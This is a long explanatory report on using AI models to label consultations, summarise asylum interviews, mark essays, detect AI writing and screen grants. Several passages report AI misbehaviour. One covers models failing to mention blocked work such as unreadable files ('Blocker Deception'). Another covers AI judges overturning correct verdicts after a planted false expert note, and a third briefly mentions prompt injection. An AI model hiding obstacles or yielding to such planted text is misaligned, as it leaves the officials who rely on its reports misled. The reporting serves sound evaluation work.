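The government's announcement about the water review contains another comparison that favours Consult. Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This favours Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The F1 scores, which compare Consult with each group separately, show a much smaller advantage.

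The Department for Transport tested CAT both with and without people seeing its labels first. In the blind test, people and CAT labelled 9,098 responses independently, and CAT scored an F1 of 0.75 and a kappa of 0.71. In live use, researchers corrected labels that CAT had already supplied, and the scores were 0.93 and 0.91. The blind score is the better guide to what the tool can do alone, but the two tests used different questions, so the gap does not measure how much the visible labels influenced people.

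On a subset of questions where several people had labelled the same responses, CAT generally agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another. Models from 2025 were therefore already roughly as reliable as a trained person at sorting short texts into an agreed list of themes. The department estimates that CAT saves 50–70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation.

### Errors that a total can hide

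Officials can tolerate many errors in a consultation because they mostly want to know which themes are common. The same errors could decide a student's appeal, because the appeals officer needs to know what that one student wrote.

Language models can credit people with views or facts that are not theirs. In CAT's blind test, the tool found most of the themes that people had found but added many that they had not (recall 0.90, precision 0.71). Reviewers of the live consultations complained that it sometimes "read too much between the lines", and in a few cases it mistook the sentiment of a response. In an appeal file, a model could turn a tutor's remark that a student "seemed unwell" into the student's own report of an illness.

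Omissions like the email on page 63 are harder to spot. When CAT drew up its own lists of themes in the blind test, it missed 41 of the 165 themes people had identified. It found 57% of them on its worst question and 85% on its best. Staff who use CAT read a sample of responses to catch missing themes before the labelling begins, but an officer who reads only a chatbot's summary of an appeal does not check it for omissions.

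Small errors of either kind add up to wrong counts. In the benefits consultation, reviewers added 19,047 labels to Consult's and removed 6,498, so by their standard the tool had undercounted the themes by about 12,500 mentions. The order of the themes hardly changed: they moved half a place on average, and none moved more than three. On one question, the correlation between CAT's ranking and the human ranking dropped to 0.51, because two-thirds of the themes were almost equally common and small miscounts changed their order.

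CAT added too many themes and Consult too few, so an institution cannot assume that a new tool will err in either direction.

Both tools at least make the model label each response separately, and ordinary software then counts the labels. An officer who uploads 100 files to a chatbot and asks how many mention illness may get a number that the model generated without checking each file. The number can also change when somebody asks again, as Texas A&M found when an AI tool gave different counts of courses.

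Longer documents give a model more chances to make mistakes. Responses that reviewers of Consult finished in under five seconds averaged 14 words and 0.40 corrections, while those that took over a minute averaged 70 words and 0.72 corrections. This does not prove that length itself causes mistakes, because longer answers usually raise more themes, but a ninety-page appeal is several hundred times longer than the 70-word average.

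The order of documents can also matter, because a model may miss an item in one position that it would pick up in another. CAT therefore reads the responses several times in different random orders and merges the themes. This improved its results, but the Department for Transport does not give a separate figure for the effect of order.

The model assigned near-certain probabilities to every label the team tested, including those that human reviewers rejected. The department therefore could not use these probabilities to identify doubtful labels, as it had hoped to do. An officer who checks only the answers a model marks as uncertain may miss errors.

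### Summaries of asylum interviews

A summary is harder to score than a label because two good summaries of the same interview can differ. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) combined several measures to assess a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide whether a claimant gets protection. These transcripts can run to 50 pages or more.

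The pilot ran in two eight-week phases between May and October 2024, in two offices that happened to be available. Sixty officials used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, with 15 in each comparison group. The officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. According to their own records, officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%.

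Technical specialists checked every summary before officials saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office does not publish how many of those were inaccurate and how many were incomplete. The pilot used a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the 9% is not an estimate of the error rate for current models.

A sample of decisions showed about the same quality in both groups, but the officials never saw the summaries that the specialists had rejected. The pilot therefore measured only the effect of summaries that had passed inspection, and the 23 minutes does not appear to include the specialists' time. An office without the specialists would save their wages, but its officials would also receive the faulty summaries.

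Officials also found the summaries awkward to check, because they did not give the page where each fact came from. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot simple, but some officials told interviewers that they saved little time as a result. In a survey with 26 replies, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 42% said it contained the right amount of information.

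*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the faulty summaries were distributed by nationality, language or complexity of the case. If they were concentrated among people who spoke through an interpreter, for example, those claimants would face a much higher risk than 9%. The Home Office itself said the pilot was too small to test for differences in outcome across all groups.

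The tool came into regular use in April 2026, and that month a member of parliament asked how the department kept faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. In *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), replied that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that the department regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions. He did not mention specialists checking each summary before caseworkers see it, and wrote that the approach to continuing evaluation was still "being set out". If officials do read every transcript in full, the summary can save time only when they return to a case or look for a passage. The pilot did not measure that saving separately from time saved by reading less carefully.

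### How the wording of the request changes the reading

The Department for Transport found that minor changes to its prompts altered CAT's results, and it had to rewrite and retest the prompts whenever it moved to a new model. Changing the purpose of a request can have a much larger effect.

Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four leading models from early 2026 on six descriptions of workplaces where the use of AI was associated with some result, such as better performance. None of the descriptions contained enough evidence to show that the AI use caused the result. The models' responses included a warning about this in 92–100% of trials, depending on the model, when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in 7–18% when it asked for practical advice on the same figures. Only one of the 200 responses to prompts for a concrete recommendation or a rationale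 included the warning.

When a short follow-up asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, they restored the warning in 71–100% of cases. They could evidently produce the warning, but the request for advice had suppressed it. The experiment used business statistics, but the same problem probably arises with case files. An officer who types "draft the decision" is asking for a confident document and may have to ask separately what cannot be established from the file.

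### When the prompt suggests a conclusion

Staff often give a model somebody else's opinion along with the evidence. The appeal file contains the department's reply, which argues that the appeal should fail, and an officer may add that a colleague has "already looked at this one". *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect such a remark can have on a model, even when the model can check the facts.

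Their November 2026 study tested AI judges, models that grade the work of other AI systems. Each judge could inspect the finished work by opening files, running code and searching databases. Each judge first graded every item three times without any hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the grading with one added sentence, which said that a domain expert, whom they had invented, had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The main measure was the share of correct verdicts that became wrong.

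The false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, and it overturned some for all four judges on all five sets of tasks. In one case an AI agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still failed the work in deference to the "expert". Two of the judges were Claude models made by Anthropic. In 67–75% of their harmful reversals, as here, the model's own text reached the right conclusion but its verdict contradicted it. Reversals became somewhat more common for both Claude models as the number of investigation steps rose, but less common for the two smaller judges.

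The wording and position of the note mattered:

- A note worded with "definitely" had more effect than one with "might", and a note credited to a domain expert had more than one credited to another AI. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.
- On four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure did more damage than a false claim of success.
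- A note in the standing instructions or at the end of the prompt had about twice the effect of the same note in the middle of the record.

Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on one of the Claude models. A single line telling it not to rely on earlier reviews cut the harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. The line also made the judge less likely to correct its own errors after seeing a false note. It corrected 30% of its wrong verdicts without the line and 12% with it. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for every finding barely helped, lowering the harmful rate from 18% to 16%.

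The study used mostly computing tasks with checkable answers, and the judges did better where they could run tests. Appeals can't be tested this way, which is some reason to expect a larger effect there, though the study did not measure it. The risk is most obvious if an office has one model label appeals "weak" or "strong" and passes the label to a second model that drafts the decision, because the second model will treat the label as a finding even if it is wrong.

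Text in an uploaded document can steer the model, whether or not anyone intended it to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the company's models against deliberate attempts to do this, known as prompt injection.

### Files the model could not read

OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol, in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An office that upgrades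 to a newer model can therefore get better work overall but fewer warnings when something goes wrong.

An unreported failure to read a file does limited harm when an officer uploads one file and knows what is in it. If a doctor's letter failed to open, the answer will probably look odd. In a batch of 100 appeals, nobody knows what is in each file. Suppose four files are photographs of handwritten letters that the software could not turn into text. The model may still return a table with 100 rows and put "no illness mentioned" beside those four. The officer cannot tell from the table which "no illness mentioned" entries belong to files the model could not read.

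The gaps are also unlikely to be random, because photographed, handwritten and badly scanned documents tend to come from people without a scanner or somebody to help them. The problem would barely affect an overall accuracy figure, since four wrong rows in 100 still leave 96% right. The office can easily catch some of these failures by having ordinary software record how much text it extracted from each file and send any file with no text to a person.

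### A test in which the model beat doctors

Some of the best evidence for delegation comes from medicine. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a study by Microsoft researchers of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), a coordinating program has a language model act as a panel of clinicians, who decide what to ask about the patient, which examinations matter and which tests to order. The system revises its hypotheses after each result and orders more tests if needed. Earlier medical models typically received all the symptoms and results at once, much as a chatbot receives an appeal file.

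박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On a separate set of emergency department cases, which were closer to everyday practice, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

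Those are large margins, and the emergency cases show that they do not depend entirely on unusual cases. But the physicians were general practitioners and internists, and a hospital would normally pass the hardest cases to specialists or a team. The test was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft and a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, plan to study the system with real patients.

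The result is strong evidence that models can do work that requires trained judgement, but how far it applies to an appeals office is less clear. Each medical case had a known diagnosis to mark the answer against, and the system could ask for a missing test and get the result. In an appeal, experienced officers may disagree about the right outcome, and the model usually has only what the officer uploaded.

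### Applying a published score to other files

A published score measures how one version of a system, with one set of prompts, performed on one set of documents. It can help an institution decide which tools to try. The Consult and CAT evaluations give a council with 20,000 short comments on a parking scheme good reason to try a similar tool, but they are very little evidence of how well one would handle a university's ninety-page appeals. Even within one evaluation, CAT's blind F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the question, and some of that variation came from the human labels. The Department for Transport concluded that institutions need to evaluate off-the-shelf AI tools thoroughly for the task at hand.

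Precision also depends on how common the model's target is. In the table of 100 appeals, the model wrongly marked 8 of the 80 files without a message about illness, or 10%. Suppose only five of another faculty's 100 appeals contain such a message, and the model errs at the same rates. It will find four of the five and wrongly mark nine or ten others, so precision will fall from 67% to about 30%.

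An average can hide poor results for some groups. The Department for Transport found no consistent difference in CAT's accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or first language. But it had recruited participants through an online research panel, and only seven of them had no formal qualifications. The Incubator for AI found that Consult worked equally well for respondents with and without a disability. Neither result covers students who write in a second language while ill.

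A university can get more relevant figures by testing the model on its own closed cases, but a small test leaves a wide margin of error. If the model finds 16 of the 20 messages in the 100 old appeals, its true recall on such files could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. To narrow that range, the office needs many more files that contain a message, and an officer has to read them before seeing the model's answers.

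## Using AI to mark, admit and discipline students

A university can test a model on marking more easily than on appeals, because each year it gains thousands of essays that staff have already marked. The model receives an essay, the question and perhaps the marking criteria, and returns a mark that may count towards the student's degree.

### Marking university essays

For *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each mark 761 psychology assignments out of 100. The assignments came from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, and were used with the students' consent. The researchers ran the models in March 2026 and gave them no marked examples, much as if a lecturer had pasted an essay into a chatbot. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best prompt for each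 model and reported accuracy on the other 608.

The main measure of agreement with staff is weighted kappa, in which each disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its size, so a mark ten points out counts four times as much as one five points out. The highest agreement was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no model came first everywhere. At Manchester Metropolitan, even the best model put only 37% of assignments in the same degree class as staff did.

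All three models bunched their marks around 61. On average, they gave assignments that staff had marked below 50 almost 12 points more than staff had, and first-class assignments (70 or above) almost 12 points less. When staff had marked two essays ten points apart, the models typically put them about three points apart. Because most essays are near the middle, a model that does this can look accurate on average and still be badly wrong about who fails and who gets a first.

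Better instructions did little to fix the problem. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts on each model, some with the university's full rubric, which describes what earns each grade. The rubric made Gemini's marks about 1.3 points less accurate and made no difference to the other two models. Telling the models how many students usually get each grade made Claude's and Gemini's marks about half a point more accurate, but telling them not to bunch the marks helped none of them. Elaborate procedures can also do worse than simple ones. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), marks from a plain request to GPT-5 agreed more closely with a human marker's than marks from a pipeline that split the marking into steps.

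Having a second model check the first, as a second marker would, may not catch its errors, because all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, against the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with staff least. Checking only for consistency would have made the models look reliable, because when each model marked 165 assignments five times, the degree class stayed the same for 87–99% of them, depending on the model.

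Some of the disagreement may arise because the models give higher marks for certain features of writing. Measurable features such as length and range of vocabulary, together with the university the student attended, explained 11% of the variation in staff marks but 32–37% of the variation in each model's marks. The models tended to give higher marks to writing with more complex sentences, while sentence complexity had no detectable connection with staff marks. This could disadvantage students who write plainly or in a second language, although the study did not compare such groups.

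Human markers don't always agree with each other either. In older studies of comparable work, the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The strongest model's correlation with staff marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, well inside that range, but around 0.45 at the other two universities, just below it. Each assignment had only one agreed mark, so Corsi and colleagues could not measure how much their own markers would have disagreed.

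### School exams, where models do better

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) uses 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners marked each answer separately. The models received the question, the mark scheme and a one-line instruction.

| Work | Answers | Best model against examiners | Examiners against each other |
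|---|---|---|---|
| English essays | 899 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | 6,013 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | 25,622 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

By this measure (again weighted kappa), the best models agreed more closely with the examiners than the examiners did with each other, and most other models were not far behind. Marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120. The researchers work for Medly AI, the answers came from the company's own mock exams, and the English result is based on eight questions. Still, the test was large and included a proper human comparison, and its results favour the models.

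Two differences between the studies help reconcile their results. A GCSE mark scheme specifies what earns each mark on a given question, whereas a university rubric describes good work in general and leaves the marker to apply it. Fox and colleagues also sampled answers from the full range of ability, which tends to raise kappa. A school with a detailed mark scheme therefore has more reason for confidence in AI marking than a philosophy department does, but the figure from one setting can't be applied to the other.

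Even with a detailed rubric, a model can be too generous or too harsh. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues tested older models on about 1,500 trial exam essays from Estonia, where EU law classes such marking as high-risk. On a 27-point scale, GPT-4.1 gave final-year pupils 4.7 points more than the human average, and still 4.3 more when told to be less lenient. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave younger pupils 3.7 points less. Human marking had problems too. In the real 2024 exam, 60% of the 96 pupils who appealed got a higher mark.

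### The scoring fault in Massachusetts

Some American states already use software to score essays in school tests. These scoring engines are older than chatbots and narrower, because the contractor trains each one on thousands of essays that people have scored. According to the Massachusetts education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, software gives the first score in grades 3 to 8 and people rescore 10% of the essays. In grade 10, software and a person both score every essay.

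In July 2025 a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that three pupils' scores did not fit their essays. Two scores were off by one or two points. The third essay had scored zero out of seven, but a district official gave it a six. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the state traced the problem to a technical fault affecting about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, and that the contractor rescored the affected essays.

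The 1,400 wrongly scored essays were only 0.2% of the total, but a random tenth of all the essays would have included about 140 of them. Somebody ought to have noticed a zero that should have been a six, yet the state learned of the fault only during the weeks when districts could query preliminary results. The teacher had an advantage over the people who checked the sample, because she or he knew the pupils.

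In Texas, requests to rescore written answers in the state's reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026 as more schools learned that they could ask (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). Human scorers then raised more than 13,300 scores, or about one in five. This share is not the automated scoring engine's error rate, because schools presumably asked about the results they doubted, and people had given 42% of the scores that went up. The state estimates that scoring everything by hand would cost another $15–20 million a year and delay the results.

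### Reading applications

Selective universities read far more applications than they accept, so their admissions offices, like exam boards, have reason to want help. At Virginia Tech, two people used to score each of an applicant's four short essays. Now one person and an AI system score each essay, and a second person reads it only if the two scores differ by more than two points, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The university told Fortune (2025) that it uses the AI score only to confirm the human one.

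The check works when the reader and the software make different mistakes. Suppose an essay deserves 10 out of 12, a tired reader gives it 6, and the AI gives it 7 because it bunches its scores as the marking models did. The scores differ by only one point, so nobody reads the essay again. Virginia Tech's system may not bunch its scores, but the university would have to send some essays to a second person, even when the first two scores agree, to find out.

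Other universities use AI earlier in the process. The University of North Carolina uses programs to extract "data points" from essays and school transcripts, and says that trained people evaluate every application in full. Georgia Tech uses AI to evaluate transfer students' transcripts. Caltech has an AI interview tool that questions applicants about their research projects, which its admissions director calls "a gauge of authenticity". In all these cases a person sees the AI output before any decision, but how well this protects applicants depends on how much of the application that person still reads.

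### What sways a model when only one person can win

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, August 2026) shows how a model may use facts about an applicant that should not matter. In the experiment, five models played a professor who receives requests for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. In a pilot, the models got one request at a time and approved every one, whatever country it came from. The researchers then let the models approve only one of two requesters, who were identical except that one came from the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and the other from the Global South. The main experiment used more than 300,000 prompts.

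| Model | Chose the Global South requester |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% |

The three large models seem to have been responding to poverty. If the southern country was ten times richer, its requester's odds of success fell to about a tenth. Between countries of equal income, the preference mostly disappeared, and GPT-4o, if anything, favoured the North. The two small models favoured the North even at equal income. Both can run on a laptop, so a university that keeps applications on its own machines for privacy might well choose one of them.

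Academic rank also affected the models' choices. Given a choice of four ranks, GPT-4o picked the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions. Claude usually did the same when the request was for an article or dataset, but preferred the tenured professor when it was for a CV. The models hardly ever chose an undergraduate, and in 353 of the 355 cases where one did, the undergraduate was listed first. Order also affected the choice between countries. Across the five models, listing the southern requester first multiplied the odds of choosing that person by 4.5.

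None of these requests was a university application, and real applicants differ in more than nationality. Some people would defend helping the poorer requester as a fair way to break a tie, but an admissions office would want to make that choice itself and publish it. The pilot matters most for anyone planning an audit. The preference appeared only when the model had to rank people, which is most of what admissions offices do, so an office that tested its model on single applications might see no preference.

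### Asking ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay

In 2023 an animal science professor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his graduating students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It answered yes for every essay, and he told the class that they would get incomplete grades. The university temporarily withheld diplomas. According to Fox News' *Texas university launches investigation*, no student failed as a result. The university cleared some students, others wrote a new assignment, and at least one admitted using ChatGPT in the course.

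ChatGPT cannot check whether it wrote a student's essay, because the model does not retain what it generates. OpenAI may still have the student's conversation on its servers, but a professor's chat cannot search other people's accounts. The model receives only the essay and the professor's question, and it generates a likely answer. A tidy essay followed by "Did you write this?" may make "yes" the likely answer, even if the student wrote it.

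The essay's style might still give the model some evidence, so its answer isn't necessarily random. But a guess based on style is worded like a memory, and a professor who reads "I wrote this" takes it as a confession. Nobody has measured how often such answers are false for the kind of essay in question.

### How detectors work

AI detectors estimate whether a text came from a language model. Many rely on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave the N tokens of an essay the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). An essay in which every token had a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a less predictable essay has a higher perplexity. Detectors may also measure burstiness, the variation in rhythm from sentence to sentence. They treat predictable, evenly paced prose as a sign of AI.

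Other detectors learn the difference between human and AI writing from examples. Pangram, one of the stronger products, is itself a language model. It splits a text into segments, estimates the probability that each is AI-written, and combines these probabilities into a label such as "human", "mixed" or "AI".

Unlike a plagiarism checker, neither kind identifies a source passage that anyone can compare with the student's. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism tools, points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that a detector produces a number without an explanation. A student can't rebut that number as they could a matched paragraph.

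People also write predictable prose. Detection platforms in China have rated passages from Lu Xun and Zhu Ziqing, two classic authors of the last century, as more than 80% AI-generated, according to People's Daily Online's *As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses, questions arise* (2026). One scholar there suggests that the supposed marks of AI style largely come from classic literature. Famous texts may also score highly because they appear many times in models' training data, which makes them easy for models to predict.

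### Measured error rates

The most quoted figure against AI detectors comes from an early test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Goldbach still cited it in November 2026. The test was small, and better detectors have since replaced the ones it used, so it is weak evidence about current products.

Recent results are much better. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and another leading detector, GPTZero, classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts without error. But zero errors on 200 human texts is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 1.5%, and the AI texts were pieces such as news articles and research abstracts, so the result may not apply to a first-year student's essay.

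*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two AI detectors on real application essays from before the release of ChatGPT, so nearly any flag had to be false. Both had very low false positive rates when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. Counting "mixed" as well raised both rates, and combining this with a looser confidence threshold raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. A university that treats "mixed" as grounds for an accusation should therefore expect a much higher false positive rate than the advertised one.

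The rates were also higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant had sent several essays. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 1%, a student who hands in 30 honest essays over a degree has a 26% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

Detector results for one student's essays are probably not independent, since a student's style carries over from one essay to the next. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that scores from both detectors tended to rise with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, which universities teach students to use. The correlations were roughly 0.3. The same study found that high scores on AI text largely disappeared after the text was reworded to sound human, so students who cheat are more likely to escape detection if they take this extra step.

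Two good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles. Pangram had labelled 108 of those AI, while GPTZero labelled them human.

### How many flagged students are innocent

Like precision in the appeals example, the share of accused students who are innocent depends on the base rate, which here is the proportion of essays that AI wrote. A false positive rate of 1% therefore does not mean that 1% of accused students are innocent.

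A university might run 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 90% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If AI wrote 10% of the essays, or 1,000, the detector correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000, so one flagged student in eleven is innocent. If AI wrote only 2%, the detector correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 98, so more than a third of the flagged students are innocent. In general, if p is the share of essays written by AI, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of the other essays that it wrongly flags, the innocent share of flagged students is f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + sp].

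| AI-written essays | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 180 | 10 | 5% |
| 2% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 73% |
| 50% | 1% | 4,500 | 50 | 1% |

The row with a 5% false positive rate could describe a group of students whose writing style the detector handles badly, at a university whose overall rate looks fine. Even in the last row, the university accuses 50 honest students, and it cannot tell from the score which students they are. Defenders of the detectors can use this row to argue that cheating is now so common that nearly every flag is right, and they may well be correct about the share.

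Even when a detector correctly flags AI use, the student may have done nothing wrong. Surveys in 2025 found that 88% of British undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work, and much of that use may have been within the rules. A student may have had a chatbot tidy the grammar, suggest an outline or write the whole piece, and the Chinese scholars point out that current detectors cannot distinguish these uses.

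### What universities did with the scores

The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had nearly 6,000 suspected misconduct cases in 2024, about nine in ten of them related to AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of all the cases after investigation. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, published six case summaries in July 2025. In one case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a university called an international student to a viva, an oral examination, after Turnitin flagged their coursework. It gave the student a zero because their answers were poor. The university had not shown the student any of its evidence beforehand, and the student said the delay had affected their recall. The OIA upheld the student's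 complaint.

In another case, a misconduct panel recorded that a student had admitted to using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the transcript and found that the student had only mentioned using Google to look up synonyms. The university had not looked at notes or drafts, although its own procedures required it to request them, or considered whether the detector might be less reliable for a non-native writer. The OIA accepted a separate finding that the student had received too much help from someone else. A third student, accused partly because of fake references, produced the real sources and earlier drafts. The OIA was concerned that the university had not shown why it found this evidence unpersuasive, and the university agreed to reconsider the case.

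People made the final decision in all of these cases, so the universities could truthfully have said that no student lost marks because of a machine's output alone. But once the score had raised suspicion, staff seem to have let it influence how they read the rest of the evidence. The OIA chose which case summaries to publish, so they do not show how common this is. Its guidance, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025), puts the burden of proof on the university.

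In one complaint, a business student ran the feedback on a dissertation through an AI detector and accused the marker of using AI. The university replied that such tools were not conclusive and that the marker had used a template, and the OIA agreed.

Some Chinese universities have gone further and set a limit on the score. Students cannot defend a thesis whose "AI rate" is above the limit, even if it passes the plagiarism check. One student's thesis still scored 30% after five rounds of revision. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, told the news agency Xinhua that the limits are easy to administer and may deter cheating, but lack strong scientific support. The limits have also created a grey market in services that promise to lower the score, and led honest students to rewrite good sentences just to lower theirs.

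Several American universities have rejected AI detectors. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) lists Yale, which has disabled Turnitin's detector, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which decided not to offer one. Washington State University cancelled its detector contract in February 2026. The detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and the university estimated that a 1% false positive rate would mean almost 1,500 false flags. From 2023 to 2025, the university's hearing boards cleared the student in a third of the AI cases they heard, because the university had no evidence beyond the detector's result.

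### The case for keeping detectors

The defenders' best argument is that without a detector, a university relies on markers to notice AI writing, and they are often bad at it. In a 2024 study at the University of Reading, Peter Scarfe and colleagues secretly submitted AI-written answers to online psychology exams, and the markers failed to flag 94% of them. A detector's bias can at least be measured and its threshold raised. Markers have no measured false positive rate, and they may well wrongly suspect the same second-language and autistic students.

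Doing nothing about AI misuse also harms students who do their own work, because they compete with those who don't. In November 2026, England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE published research drawing on staff and students from at least 127 institutions. It found that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement of their own, sometimes in minutes.

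These are good reasons to let a strong detector, set to flag only its clearest cases, prompt a closer look, but weaker reasons to let it decide anything. A second flag on the same student does not prove misconduct either. One student with autism who complained to the OIA had already faced a false alarm over an earlier essay when the software flagged another. The university gave the new essay a zero, and withdrew its finding of misconduct only after the ombudsman made it reconsider the student's planning notes and other evidence.

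A university that suspects a student of AI fraud has to check the evidence properly. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) describes a marketing student at the University of Groningen whose reference list contained AI errors. He admitted at once that he had used ChatGPT to reorganise the list, and produced an earlier version without the errors. The examination board still found him guilty of fraud. An appeals board agreed, partly because the thesis cited three sources that were missing from the list and that the university believed were made up. The case reached the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, in the summer of 2026. The judge searched for the three sources on a computer and found a matching publication for each.

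## Screening grants and courses with a prompt

Some American institutions have used chatbots to check hundreds or thousands of grants and courses against a new policy. The scale is larger than in a misconduct case, which concerns one student and a piece of work that somebody can reread.

An official turns the policy into a question, such as "Does this course promote an ideology?", and sends it to a language model with a short description of each grant or course. Officials sort the answers in a spreadsheet, then cancel, investigate or rewrite the items marked "yes".

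A specialist screening grants or courses by hand would have to work out what the policy covers, read the application or syllabus, and decide what should happen to it. An office using a chatbot can skip all three steps without noticing. The question may depend on a word that nobody has defined. The model may receive two sentences about a project described in fifty pages. And officials may treat a "yes" as a decision to cancel, although it means only that the item is related to a topic.

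Screening can work well when the question is clear. A funder looking for its grants on coral reefs can expect a model to recognise one about "bleaching off Queensland", which a search for "coral" would miss. The British consultation tools sort short texts into agreed themes about as reliably as trained people do. But analysts there settled the themes before labelling began, and one wrong label barely changed a total. In the largest American case, nobody defined the theme, and somebody could lose a grant because of one label.

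### More than 1,400 humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for historical research, archives, museums and documentaries. In January 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in government. In early April the NEH terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. The judge in the lawsuit that followed described this as the largest mass termination of awarded grants since the agency's creation in 1965 (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

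Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by Trump, drew up much of the list. According to the plaintiffs' court filings, one of them gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The employee asked for answers of fewer than 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No" and included a brief explanation. The answers went into a spreadsheet beside the grants. The employee also found grants for the list by searching the descriptions for words connected with race, ethnicity and sexuality.

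The employee had not told ChatGPT what "DEI" meant, and the executive order did not define it either. For a humanities grant, the term has at least three possible meanings. It could cover only grants that pay for diversity training or similar programmes. It could also cover grants that an agency awarded partly because of the applicant's race or sex. On the broadest reading, it covers any research about women or a minority. A history of a Black church would count as DEI on the broadest reading but not on the first. Most of the political argument is about which meaning the government should use. The employee left that choice to ChatGPT, which may have applied a different meaning to each grant.

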